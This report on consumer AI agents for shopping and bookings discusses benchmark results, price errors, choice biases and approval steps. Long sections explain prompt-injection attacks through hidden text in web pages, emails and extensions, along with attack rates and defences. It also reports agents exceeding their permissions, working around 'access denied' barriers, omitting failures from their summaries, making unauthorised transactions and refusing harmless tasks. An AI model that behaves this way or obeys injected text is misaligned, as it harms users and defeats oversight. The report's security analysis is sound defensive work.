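The researchers ran eight models in a single scaffold, OpenClaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the most tasks, 33.3%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 26.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 9.8% and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Sonnet completed 44.2% of the daily-life tasks but 23.1% of the travel tasks. Each Sonnet attempt cost $7.51 on average, or roughly $23 per completed task.

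OpenAI reports a score of 93% for GPT-5.4 on Online-Mind2Web, which is hard to reconcile with the 6.5% on ClawBench. The gap may be partly because ClawBench requires the agent to reach the final submission and uses OpenClaw, which isn't the scaffold OpenAI uses. The ClawBench result therefore doesn't measure ChatGPT. The models are also several generations behind those available in December 2026.

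The judge in this study was another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, so its scores could have been biased towards Sonnet's attempts. Human reviewers put the success rate of those attempts at 34.6%, slightly higher than the judge did, so there is no sign of this bias.

For GPT-5.4, the judge was much less reliable than its 85% agreement with human reviewers suggests. The judge passed ten of the 153 attempts and the reviewers passed 13, but they disagreed on 23, so no attempt passed both reviews. A judge that failed every attempt would have agreed with the reviewers more often, 91.5% of the time. GPT-5.4's low score is still credible, since both the judge and the reviewers put it below 9%, but the judge's verdicts can't be used to identify which tasks GPT-5.4 completed.

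### Where the attempts go wrong

Websites block many agents before they can properly attempt a task. Zhang and colleagues found that verification systems frequently stopped their agents, which typed unnaturally and didn't move the mouse as a person would. *Back to Basics* reports more checks as requests from one IP address increased, and describes waiting two minutes between visits to the same site.

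Tests differ in how they handle sites that block agents. Online-Mind2Web leaves out sites with strong bot protection, so its scores are probably higher than a user would see across the whole web. But a research server sending hundreds of requests may face more bot checks than an extension in a user's own browser, where they have already signed in.

Once on the site, agents often miss a requirement. Filtering and sorting mistakes made up 57.7% of Operator's errors, and navigation mistakes another 19.6%. Operator had particular trouble with numbers and dates, either ignoring a limit or entering the wrong range. If an agent searches for a table for two instead of four, every restaurant it finds may be unsuitable, however carefully it chooses. An agent can easily end up with the wrong item this way, and the confirmation page will look normal.

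Agents also stop too soon. In both studies, some filled in a form but never submitted it. Zhang and colleagues also saw agents refuse harmless tasks because of their safety rules. A user would have to finish these tasks by hand. But stopping isn't always a malfunction. Google's "Buy for me" is supposed to pause before payment, and it would fail a test that requires a submitted order unless the tester gave approval.

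Wrong prices are another problem, and most of the evidence comes from tests of shopping advice.

### Tests of released products

Published tests of consumer assistants mostly cover what they recommend, and seldom whether they can complete a purchase. This focus matches how people used assistants in late 2025. In an Adobe survey cited by Fortune (2025), more than one in three American consumers had used AI tools for shopping, mainly to research products.

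The most widely quoted figure, from September 2026, is that AI shopping assistants are wrong 86% of the time. Cawley (2026) attributes it to Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims against evidence and therefore has a commercial interest in showing that other assistants make mistakes.

The company put 220 questions about products such as laptops, mattresses and sunscreen to the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. It asked each question five times per version and collected 8,794 responses, according to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026). A question counted towards the 86% if its roughly 40 answers contained a repeatable conflict over an easily checked fact.

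This measures disagreement, though Cawley's headline wrongly calls it an error rate. If seven versions give the right price for a laptop and the eighth still gives last month's, the question counts as a conflict even though most of the answers are correct. When Product.ai checked 913 prices directly, 85% matched the current listing.

The wrong prices were off by a median of $300, and the researchers found "almost no middle ground between exactly right and badly wrong." Neither account of the study mentions any attempt to buy something. An agent making a purchase would normally see the current price at checkout, so an outdated price might do most harm earlier, by leading the agent to choose the wrong laptop.

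Product.ai reported rates of what it called "costly errors" ranging from 14% for Perplexity's paid version to 56% for Gemini's free version. Claude's rate was much lower in its paid version (21%) than in its free one (44%), but Gemini's paid version, at 54%, was almost no better than its free one. The press coverage doesn't define a costly error, so the ranking is more useful than the percentages.

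An assistant can get a product's price right and still recommend a poor choice. The Australian consumer group CHOICE reports in *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* that Meta AI recommended a portable cot the group considers potentially dangerous. In its own laboratory, CHOICE had found the mattress too soft, which could create a suffocation risk. Kmart disputed the finding with reports from other laboratories, and CHOICE had tested against a voluntary standard stricter than the legal minimum. An assistant could have explained that disagreement and let the parent decide.

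There is less evidence on checkout. Smarter Sorting's *How We Tested 5 AI Shopping Assistants Across 2,500 Interactions* reports persistent problems with checking stock and completing purchases. The product-data company devised its own standard for the test, so the result is weak evidence until an independent group repeats it.

### Did the completed task serve the user?

An agent can book a table for four at the right time, completing its task, and still choose badly by accepting a $25 no-show fee when an equally good restaurant next door charged nothing. Success rates rarely measure this kind of loss because there is no single correct choice to compare with.

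Researchers can get around the problem by changing the store and keeping the request the same. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested shopping agents in ACES, a mock online store whose text and images they could read. The study randomly varied features such as a product's position, price, rating and sponsored label. If agents buy the same product more often when it appears in the top row, the position must have caused the difference.

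A choice model puts such effects on a common scale. It gives each product i a score uᵢ, which rises with attractive features and falls with price, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

With eight identical products, each has a 12.5% chance of being chosen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best position doubles a product's odds, which raises its chance to 2/9, or 22%. If each extra dollar lowers the product's score by 0.07, the position is worth about $10 (ln 2 / 0.07). The seller could raise the price by that much and still sell as often as from an ordinary position, and the user would pay the extra $10 because of where the product appeared on the page.

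The agents all favoured products in the top row, but different models preferred different columns. They were less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored and more likely to choose those the store endorsed. Like people, they tended to prefer lower prices and better ratings, but the strength of these preferences varied widely between models. A company that replaces the model behind its shopping agent could therefore change which products its users buy, even if they make the same requests.

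*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which both customers and businesses have agents. The customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and complete a transaction. The researchers wrote the customers' preferences, so they could compare each deal with the best one available. The strongest models came close to the best result when the search step worked perfectly, but did much worse as the number of options grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

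Both studies used 2025 models in artificial markets, but newer tests have found related behaviour. For example, GPT-5.6-Sol stopped at the first page of results in its CAVEAT failures. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reported that nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 Christmas shopping trials. Claude Opus was the only one that never did, so not all current models have this weakness.

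People also favour items at the top of a list and fall for false discounts. An agent with the same biases could still save its user an evening's work. But millions of users may share one model, so its biases wouldn't vary from user to user as they do among shoppers. If the model tends to choose products in the second column, it will do so for every user, and sellers will have a strong incentive to discover this.

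The same user can also get different recommendations for the same request. When AI Mode was new, Vikati and Ong, in *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing*, repeatedly asked ChatGPT for the best travel credit card with no annual fee. It recommended a Bank of America card, then a Chase card a few hours later, and later a Bilt card. Any of the three might be reasonable, but an agent that applied for the card would apply for whichever one it chose first.

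### When the company also sells advertising

Google earns most of its money from advertising, and sellers who buy its ads want customers to choose their products, while a user who delegates a purchase wants the best product for the money. On an ordinary results page, the user can see which listings are ads and scroll past them. An agent may show only the product it picked, so the user can't tell which alternatives it rejected or why.

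The companies' stated policies address part of this. Google says it doesn't accept payment to rank a site higher in its ordinary search results. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, it promised that the ads would not influence the answers. Neither policy clearly covers the other decisions a shopping agent makes, such as which stores to visit, which listings to open and when to stop looking.

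Advertising could affect the agent's choice even if the company keeps its promise. An agent that favours the top row of a retailer's page will favour whoever bought that space. In the ACES experiments, agents were less likely to choose a product labelled as sponsored, so a seller could benefit more from a paid position that carries no label.

There is some evidence that Google's AI shopping results show higher prices, though not that advertising is the reason. In August 2026, the company Productrise ran the same shopping queries through AI Mode and ordinary Google search on the same days, in the United States and the United Kingdom. In *AI Mode shows the same products at prices 21.6% higher*, Fernandez (2026) reports that Productrise tracked more than two million listings over 23 days, and that products appearing in both kinds of search were priced 21.6% higher on average in AI Mode.

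PPC Land reports that the two prices differed for 38.1% of matched products, and that AI Mode's price was higher in 68.4% of those cases. AI Mode therefore showed the higher price for about 26% of all matched products, the lower price for 12% and the same price for 62%.

AI Mode also showed far fewer products, 3.9 per query against 27.8, at a median price of $149 instead of $100. AI Mode might be choosing better products, drawing on different shops or using older prices. To test whether advertising has an effect, researchers would have to compare similar sellers who do and don't buy ads, or have Google switch ads off for a random group of users.

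## Can a web page redirect the agent?

Sellers can sway a shopping agent by buying a good position on a page. Attackers can go further with prompt injection, placing text in a page, email or file so that the model mistakes it for an instruction from its user. Current agents resist most known attacks of this kind, but no company has shown that its agent resists all of them.

### Why a model can mistake a page for its user

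The agent's history, which includes the user's request and every page it has read, reaches the model as a single stream of text. The scaffold labels each part so that the model can tell the user's request from a web page, and the model is trained to respect those labels. But training doesn't guarantee this, so the model may still follow an instruction written on a web page.

Well-built conventional software keeps commands and data apart. If a diner types a command into the "name" field of a booking form, the restaurant's database stores it as a name. A language model has no equivalent of the name field, because it interprets everything it reads.

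The agent also cannot ignore every instruction on a page. Booking sites have many legitimate ones, such as "choose a date first", that it must follow to book a table. It therefore has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and an attacker will try to write one that seems to serve it.

The attacker doesn't have to own the website. A restaurant's page may include customer reviews, advertisements and embedded documents that other people wrote. Anthropic lists advertisements and embedded documents among the many possible ways to attack a browser agent.

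Users can also paste in text that contains injected instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on all but one of the company's prompt injection tests. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the model got worse at resisting instructions in text that people paste into the conversation. A model has some reason to trust pasted text because it arrives in the user's own message, but someone who pastes in a long email from a restaurant may not have read all of it.

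### What changes when the agent can act

Suppose a review on a sushi restaurant's page contains an injected instruction. If the user only wanted a recommendation, the worst likely result is a bad recommendation, which an ordinary false claim could also cause. But if the agent is working in a browser where the user is signed in, the same text could lead it to send a message in the user's name, reveal private data or spend money.

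The risk of data theft is highest when an agent reads text that strangers can write, has access to private data and can send information out.

| Agent | Reads strangers' text | Has private data | Can send data out | Worst likely result of an injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent with no access to accounts | Yes | Only what is in the request | Yes | A misleading report |
| Email assistant that can only summarise | Yes | Yes | No | A misleading summary |
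| Agent in a signed-in browser | Yes | Yes | Yes | A stranger receives the user's private messages |

An agent with permission to pay with a stored card can lose money if it reads text that redirects it, even if it can't read anything private.

It is also hard to stop an agent from sending data out. A web address can contain private information, so just loading a page can send it to whoever runs the site. In Chrome, Google therefore allows its model to generate only known, public addresses.

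ChatGPT agent met all three conditions at its launch, because OpenAI had given it a web browser and access to private data. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes how an attacker could exploit such access by hiding instructions in an email. An agent that summarises the inbox follows the instructions and forwards the user's messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so they don't have to choose a victim.

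### Weaknesses in released products

Browsers have long had a rule, called the same-origin policy, that prevents one website from reading another's data. A shop open in one tab can't read the bank balance in the next, but an agent that works across tabs may be able to read both pages.

University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with agents in early 2026. In four of them, an injection on one page could lead the agent to read data from other sites, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026). The same-origin policy then protects the user only as well as the agent resists injection.

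Other researchers have found weaknesses in specific products. In June, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company LayerX had tricked several browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counted four research teams that had broken AI agents in ten days. Their targets included Claude for Chrome and an agent's stored memory, where a malicious entry could affect tasks long after the agent had left the page.

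*BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described how a malicious browser extension, rather than a web page, could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. Making agents better at resisting web pages might not protect them from an extension that already has access to the browser.

Attackers have also begun to try this outside the laboratory. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found live websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. These pages are evidence of what attackers want, but not of how many agents have paid.

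### What the attack rates measure

Companies estimate how often attacks work by planting them in test pages and counting how often the agent follows them. The success rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets, whether the attacker can adapt to the model and which defences are on.

The table gives results from Anthropic's system cards of September and July 2026. The percentages are shares of all attempts, and the brackets show how many test scenarios the attacker broke at least once.

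| Date | Model and task | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Defences off | Defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Fable 5.1, browsing | Reused attacks developed against an older model | 10 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |
| September | Fable 5.1, coding | Software trained on the same scenarios | 200 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| July | Opus 5, browsing | Attacks by professional testers | 10 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |
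| July | Opus 4.8, browsing | Attacks by professional testers | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |

Opus 4.8 came out in May 2026, so Anthropic's models improved a lot in about two months. The browsing tests used the software behind Claude Cowork, which always has some defences on. The "on" column is therefore closer to what Cowork users would experience, although it shows the strongest setting, which Anthropic calls auto mode.

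An attacker who breaks none of 110 scenarios could still break up to about 2.7% of similar ones, at the 95% confidence level. The September attacks were also set in advance, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones.

A stronger attacker can succeed far more often against the same model. In the coding tests, two attack programs from the security company Gray Swan each had 200 attempts at each of the same 40 scenarios. With defences off, the older program succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5, and its successor in 90.93%. These tests used agents that write software, so they don't measure consumer browsing.

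Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real life. An attacker on the open web usually doesn't know exactly how the target agent works, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. These are fair reasons not to treat 90.93% as a forecast, but the comparison still shows that a low score may reflect a weak attacker.

These figures don't cover Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5.2, which it released in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the model's system card, which has a section on prompt injection.

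### Comparing companies

Gray Swan also runs a test of several companies' models. It worked with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and model developers to build the test from attacks that people submitted to public competitions. The version in Anthropic's September card has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, which involve coding, using tools or controlling a computer screen.

Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time. The rate was 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. In the July version, according to Anthropic, attackers succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time with a single attempt and 20.0% of the time with 15 attempts.

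Gray Swan conducted the tests, but Anthropic published these results and chose which models to include. It left out models that had been targets in the competitions, because the attacks were often tailored to them. That makes the comparison fairer, though rival models ran through their public services, with whatever defences those services included. Scores also depend on which attacks are used. Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added new attacks and changed part of the set-up.

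OpenAI has disclosed less than Anthropic. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* found that the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 gave a score only for resistance to known attacks through connectors, which link the model to other services. That score can't be compared with Anthropic's browsing results.

Some of the independent evidence comes from companies that sell protection. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The company reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. Although the tests cover enterprise work, they are a useful check on the idea that the newest models are immune.

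### How repeated attempts add up

The pass@k formula also applies to attacks, because an attacker needs only one success. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 9.6% for ten attempts and about 63% for 100.

Real attempts aren't independent, because some attacks work far better than others. In Gray Swan's results for the older Claude Opus 4.5, a single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

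Fable 5.1's browsing results have the same pattern. All 29 successful attacks fell in ten of the 110 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded in 29% of attempts. If each attempt had independently had the overall 2.64% chance of success, the attacker would have broken about 26 scenarios. Someone who finds an attack that works on one of the ten can use it again.

An attacker can also get past an agent's safeguards by trying repeatedly. VentureBeat reported that when Opus 4.6 controlled a computer screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

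A 1% success rate means that 1% of attacks work, not that 1% of tasks go wrong, and an ordinary user won't face 100 attacks in a row. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one page in 10,000 contains an attack, the agent loads 20 pages per task and 1% of attacks work. About one task in 50,000 would then go wrong. Someone who delegated one task a day would wait more than a century, on average, for a successful attack. A company whose agents ran a million tasks a day would have about 20 every day.

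### The defences and their costs

Suppose the injected review is meant to make the agent send the diner's phone number to an unrelated website. Several defences could stop this at different points in the task, but each makes the agent somewhat slower or less useful.

**Training.** Developers can give the model practice tasks that contain attacks and reward it for continuing with the user's request. They can also mark outside text more clearly, which Microsoft does with a technique called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

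Training does not require a separate check on each page, but it only makes mistakes less likely. It can also make a model too suspicious, so that it ignores text the user would want it to notice, such as a restaurant's request that people with allergies call before booking.

A classifier is a smaller program or model that sorts text into categories, such as harmless and suspicious. Anthropic uses probes to check the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them. Auto mode adds a second classifier, which examines the model's next tool call and blocks it if it looks dangerous. If the probes missed the malicious review, the second classifier might still block the attempt to send the phone number.

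Classifiers miss some attacks. When Opus 4.8 controlled a computer screen, the probes lowered the attack success rate only from 7.14% to 5.11%. Classifiers can also raise false alarms, for example when an agent researching prompt injection reads pages that describe it.

Classifiers that guard against one kind of misuse can also make prompt injection easier. Some of Anthropic's classifiers screen for dangerous requests about cybersecurity or biology and pass them to an older model. In the September browsing test, they did this in about 16% of attempts, but those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when an older model took over and under 1% of the time when Fable 5.1 answered directly.

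**Limits on websites.** Google announced several defences for Chrome in December 2025. One gives each task a list of sites that the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type, according to CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome*. For the sushi request, the agent might be allowed to read several review sites but type only on the restaurant's booking page. Even if the malicious review misled it, it couldn't enter the phone number on an unrelated site.

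Because the browser can enforce the list, this limit doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. But errands often lead to unexpected sites, such as a separate company that takes the restaurant's deposits. Allowing more sites makes the agent less likely to get stuck but weakens the protection. Google began with a simpler version that tracks only the sites where the agent can both read and write, and said it would adjust the system to reduce unnecessary friction.

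Chrome also has a "User Alignment Critic", a separate Gemini-based model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal. Google Cloud says the critic analyses only the action's metadata, a description of what the agent is about to do. It doesn't see the web page, so the malicious review can't influence it directly. If the agent proposes sending a phone number to a site unrelated to the booking, the critic can veto the step, and the agent must then make a new plan or hand control back to the user.

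The critic adds work to each step and may block a sensible one because it has so little information about the page. It might classify paying a deposit as unrelated to "find a table" if it doesn't have the restaurant's terms. The critic is also a poor defence against attacks that stay close to the user's goal. If injected text causes the agent to choose a different sushi restaurant, the booking still looks like what the user asked for.

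**Separate planning.** CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind that partly inspired the critic, goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the task. For the sushi booking, it would work roughly as follows:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program: find free tables, choose one near 6 p.m., then book it.
2. A second model reads the web pages and extracts values, such as the available times. It can't make tool calls.
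3. Ordinary software runs the plan and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks fixed rules about which values may go where. A rule could allow the phone number to go to the restaurant but nowhere else.

The malicious review could make the second model extract the wrong time, but it couldn't add a new step to the plan. This restriction is a much stronger barrier than asking a model to ignore the review, but it doesn't protect against false information, and it works only if the rules are correct.

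CaMeL also makes an agent somewhat less useful, because it limits how far a page can influence what the agent does next. An ordinary agent can change its plan after every result. With CaMeL, if the restaurant requires an extra form that the plan didn't allow for, the booking may fail. Some requests, such as "do what my landlord asks in this email", make it impossible to separate the agent's instructions from outside text. The user wants the agent to follow instructions in the email, so the software needs another way to decide which instructions are acceptable.

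As a last barrier, Chrome can ask the user to confirm a sensitive action.

### Can the problem be solved?

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article's more hopeful headline is based on Anthropic's July browsing test, in which no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, but only with auto mode on. Without defences, the model obeyed the injected text in 3.70% of attempts.

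In late 2025, Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per test environment had a success rate of 8.0% against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. PYMNTS described a rate of about 1% as still a meaningful risk. The later success rates of zero are better, but they came from different tests, so we can't tell exactly how much the defences improved.

Using several layers can help because an attack has to get past all of them. If the probes and the action classifier each miss one attack in ten, together they miss one in 100 if their failures are independent, but still one in ten if they fail on the same attacks. Anthropic's two layers examine different things, incoming text and outgoing actions, so one trick is less likely to defeat both, though a determined attacker will look for one that does.

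SecurityWeek's *Google Fortifies Chrome Agentic AI Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that Google wants to make attacks difficult and costly, which is a more modest aim than preventing them completely. This seems a realistic standard for small errands such as booking a restaurant, where an attacker would gain too little to justify weeks of work, but access to a signed-in email account would justify much more effort.

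Limits that ordinary software enforces deserve the most weight, because they can hold even after an attack has redirected the model. An agent that can type on only one restaurant's site and can't spend more than $100 can do limited damage. Such limits are harder to set for a general errand agent such as Gemini Tasks, because more varied errands require access to more sites and data, and an attacker can do more with that access.

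## Do approval steps catch mistakes in time?

An approval step prevents a mistake only if the agent stops before acting and the user then notices that something is wrong. OpenAI has measured several times whether its models stop, and they now almost always ask before a payment. There is far less evidence on whether users notice mistakes, though this probably matters more.

### The user's controls

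The controls differ mainly in when they require the user's attention. A confirmation requires it once, just before the agent acts, and can catch a mistake only if the prompt shows the detail that is wrong. If the agent has chosen the wrong Friday, the user could notice the mistake in "Book a table for four on Friday, 11 December?" but not in "Book a table for four on Friday?" OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) includes two sample prompts. One appears before Operator sends an email it has drafted, and the user can read the whole message. The other appears before it deletes every email under a label, and the user would have to scroll through the emails to check whether any are important.

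In a supervised mode, the user has to watch the agent throughout. OpenAI called its version "watch mode" and required it on sites where mistakes could do more harm, such as email services. The software paused Operator when the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI kept the mode in ChatGPT agent, and once the agent had entered an email or bank account, the user had to keep watching for the rest of the task. A user who watches can stop mistakes that no approval prompt would have covered, but saves little time. The software can also detect only whether the user is active on the page, and someone can move the mouse now and then without following what the agent is doing.

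Users can also take over the keyboard. This is most useful for signing in, because the agent can then continue without being given the password. Gemini Tasks can use stored passwords instead, which avoids interrupting the user but also skips a point at which they would have looked at the page. Taking over does less to protect the account than the password, because an agent in a signed-in session can do most of what the user could.

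Pre-approval moves the user's decision to the start, before anyone knows what the agent will find. "Any table between 6 and 7 with no cancellation fee" is a usable permission, while "somewhere nice on Friday" leaves nearly everything to the agent. An agent can also apply even a precise permission to tasks it wasn't meant for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of "dots", always-on agents that work across email, text messages and other services. Each test had a first task, several related ones and a final task, and what the agent was allowed to do often changed between tasks without anyone telling it. The agent went moderately beyond its permission in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in the middle and 19.7% of runs with ten.

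These violations occurred in tests that used workplace tasks, and none was severe. In a separate test where permissions changed partway through a task, the agent responded correctly in all 17 cases where the change was explicit. Someone withdrawing a permission should therefore tell the agent directly rather than rely on it to infer the change.

A spending cap needs no attention after the user sets it. It limits the size of a loss but doesn't prevent unwanted purchases within the limit. If the cap is only an instruction to the model, the model might try to get around it. In another of OpenAI's workplace tests, where agents ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" message, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. The tests were mostly low-stakes and left out OpenAI's other safeguards, but the results are a good reason to have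 the payment system enforce the cap.

A stop button helps only someone who is watching, and it may leave a job half done, with a table on hold or only one of two calendars updated. A transcript lets the user find a mistake afterwards, perhaps while they can still cancel. Most users will instead read the agent's closing summary, which may leave things out. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol tasks that needed a search tool and made the tool unavailable, 77.8% of the model's final messages omitted this, compared with 1.6% of Astra's.

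### Google's promise to ask first

When Google began rolling out its "Buy for me" checkout in Search on 13 November 2025, it promised to "always ask for your permission first" and to buy only after the shopper had confirmed the purchase and the shipping details. Google's help page describes the same order of events.

Tasks, a year later, has more varied rules. It apparently treats the original request as pre-approval for a phone booking but still asks before a purchase. Rijo reports that Tasks can pay with tokenised cards, which give the shop a substitute for the real card number. This protects the card details but doesn't affect whether Gemini has chosen the right product.

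The 2025 promise covers only the checkout feature in Search, and the reported rule for purchases in Tasks is also to ask first, so this isn't a reversal. If Google later let Tasks spend up to a cap without asking, that rule would be looser than the one for checkout, but it would break the promise only if it also applied to checkout.

One approval can now cover more decisions. With price-tracked checkout, the shopper has already chosen the item, including its size and colour, and set the price, so the confirmation page should contain few surprises. In Tasks, Gemini may have chosen the product, the shop and the delivery option. The user still taps once to approve, but would have to check far more to know that the purchase is right.

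### How often the agent makes mistakes, and how often it asks

Before launching Operator, OpenAI gave the model 100 requests of the kind it expected from users, such as purchases and email management, with the safeguards off. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. OpenAI classed the other five as irreversible to some degree or possibly severe:

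- an email to the wrong recipient
- two cases of removing labels from many emails at once
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- a wrong item in a food delivery order

With only 100 requests, the true rate of serious errors could be from about 2% to 11%. OpenAI also chose the requests before the system had any users, so they may not match what people later asked for.

The company then trained the model to ask before actions that change something outside the conversation, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. It tested this on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, and the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. Operator also refused some tasks outright, including banking transactions, and did so 94% of the time in a separate test.

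Later cards report the same kind of measure for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has the closest match.

| Date | Model | Risky actions in general | Payments | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator | 92% | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% | 98% |

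OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures were marking errors. The tests may also have changed between cards, so the small differences in the general column mean little. The high scores for payments are more informative, suggesting that the remaining failures mostly involve less critical actions, although a score rounded to 100% could still include one missed payment in 200.

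These figures count the times an agent failed to ask when it should have, but not the times it asked needlessly, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% and be almost useless. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, early users found that Operator often asked for verification, sometimes several times in one task. Sherwood News expected that supervising it would probably take longer than doing the task by hand.

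By September 2026, OpenAI was also testing its models with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask. The tests used simulated workplace software and deliberately ambiguous requests, so the rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
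|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy prevented about four in five of Sol's unauthorised transactions but little more than a third of Astra's. Astra had already learned to be careful, so the policy had fewer mistakes left to prevent, and those may have been harder to prevent. An agent doesn't ask for approval if it mistakenly treats a payment as already authorised by the user. This could explain why models can score close to 100% on asking before payments and still make unauthorised ones in tests designed to confuse them.

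### How many mistakes get through

A simple model combines the agent's part with the user's. Let e be the share of tasks in which the agent is about to make a mistake, r the chance that it asks first, and u the chance that the user notices the mistake when asked. Approval stops a mistake with probability ru, so the share of tasks in which a mistake gets through is:

e(1 − ru)

Operator made five serious errors in 100 tasks, so e = 5%, and its test of risky actions gives r = 92%. If users catch half of the mistakes they are asked to approve, 0.05 × (1 − 0.92 × 0.5) = 2.7% of tasks still go wrong. If they catch 95%, the share falls to 0.6%.

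| Chance that the user notices (u) | Agent asks 92% of the time | Agent always asks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 0.25% |
| 100% | 0.4% | 0% |

When users notice half of the mistakes (u = 50%), perfecting the agent's side (r) lowers the failure rate only from 2.7% to 2.5%. Raising u to 80% instead halves the failure rate. OpenAI and its competitors have worked mostly on r, which they can train and test without involving users.

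OpenAI reported that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. If asking was the only safeguard at work, and Operator asked about 92% of its mistakes, users must have caught about 98% of the mistakes put in front of them (0.90 / 0.92). OpenAI didn't report how often users actually caught them, so the 90% is best read as what confirmations could achieve with very attentive users.

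The calculation assumes that the agent asks for approval equally often whether or not it is making a mistake, and that users notice the mistakes it asks about as often as they would notice any others. Both assumptions are doubtful. An agent that has misread a request may not realise that it needs permission. Suppose it asks before 92% of all risky actions but before only 60% of its mistaken ones. Even if users notice 95% of the mistakes it asks about, 2.2% of tasks would then go wrong instead of 0.6%. The mistakes an agent does ask about may also be the hardest to spot, such as a booking for the wrong Friday.

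The model also leaves out the harm from false alarms. A nervous user who rejects every second restaurant booking will stop many mistakes, but will also block many correct bookings.

### Do users notice?

None of OpenAI's confirmation figures measures whether a person spotted the mistake. The nearest evidence comes from research on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's proposals without checking them enough. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, volunteers carried out a simulated flight task with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it, because they missed events it failed to flag. Some also followed its wrong advice when their other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it.

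Flying a simulator is very different from approving a grocery order, and the result can't be used to set a value for u. But in both cases the system is usually right, which matters because people learn that checking rarely finds a mistake. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 5% of tasks and asks for approval once per task, its user sees about 19 good proposals for every bad one. If it asks three times per task and the mistake appears in only one of the prompts, the ratio is 59 to one.

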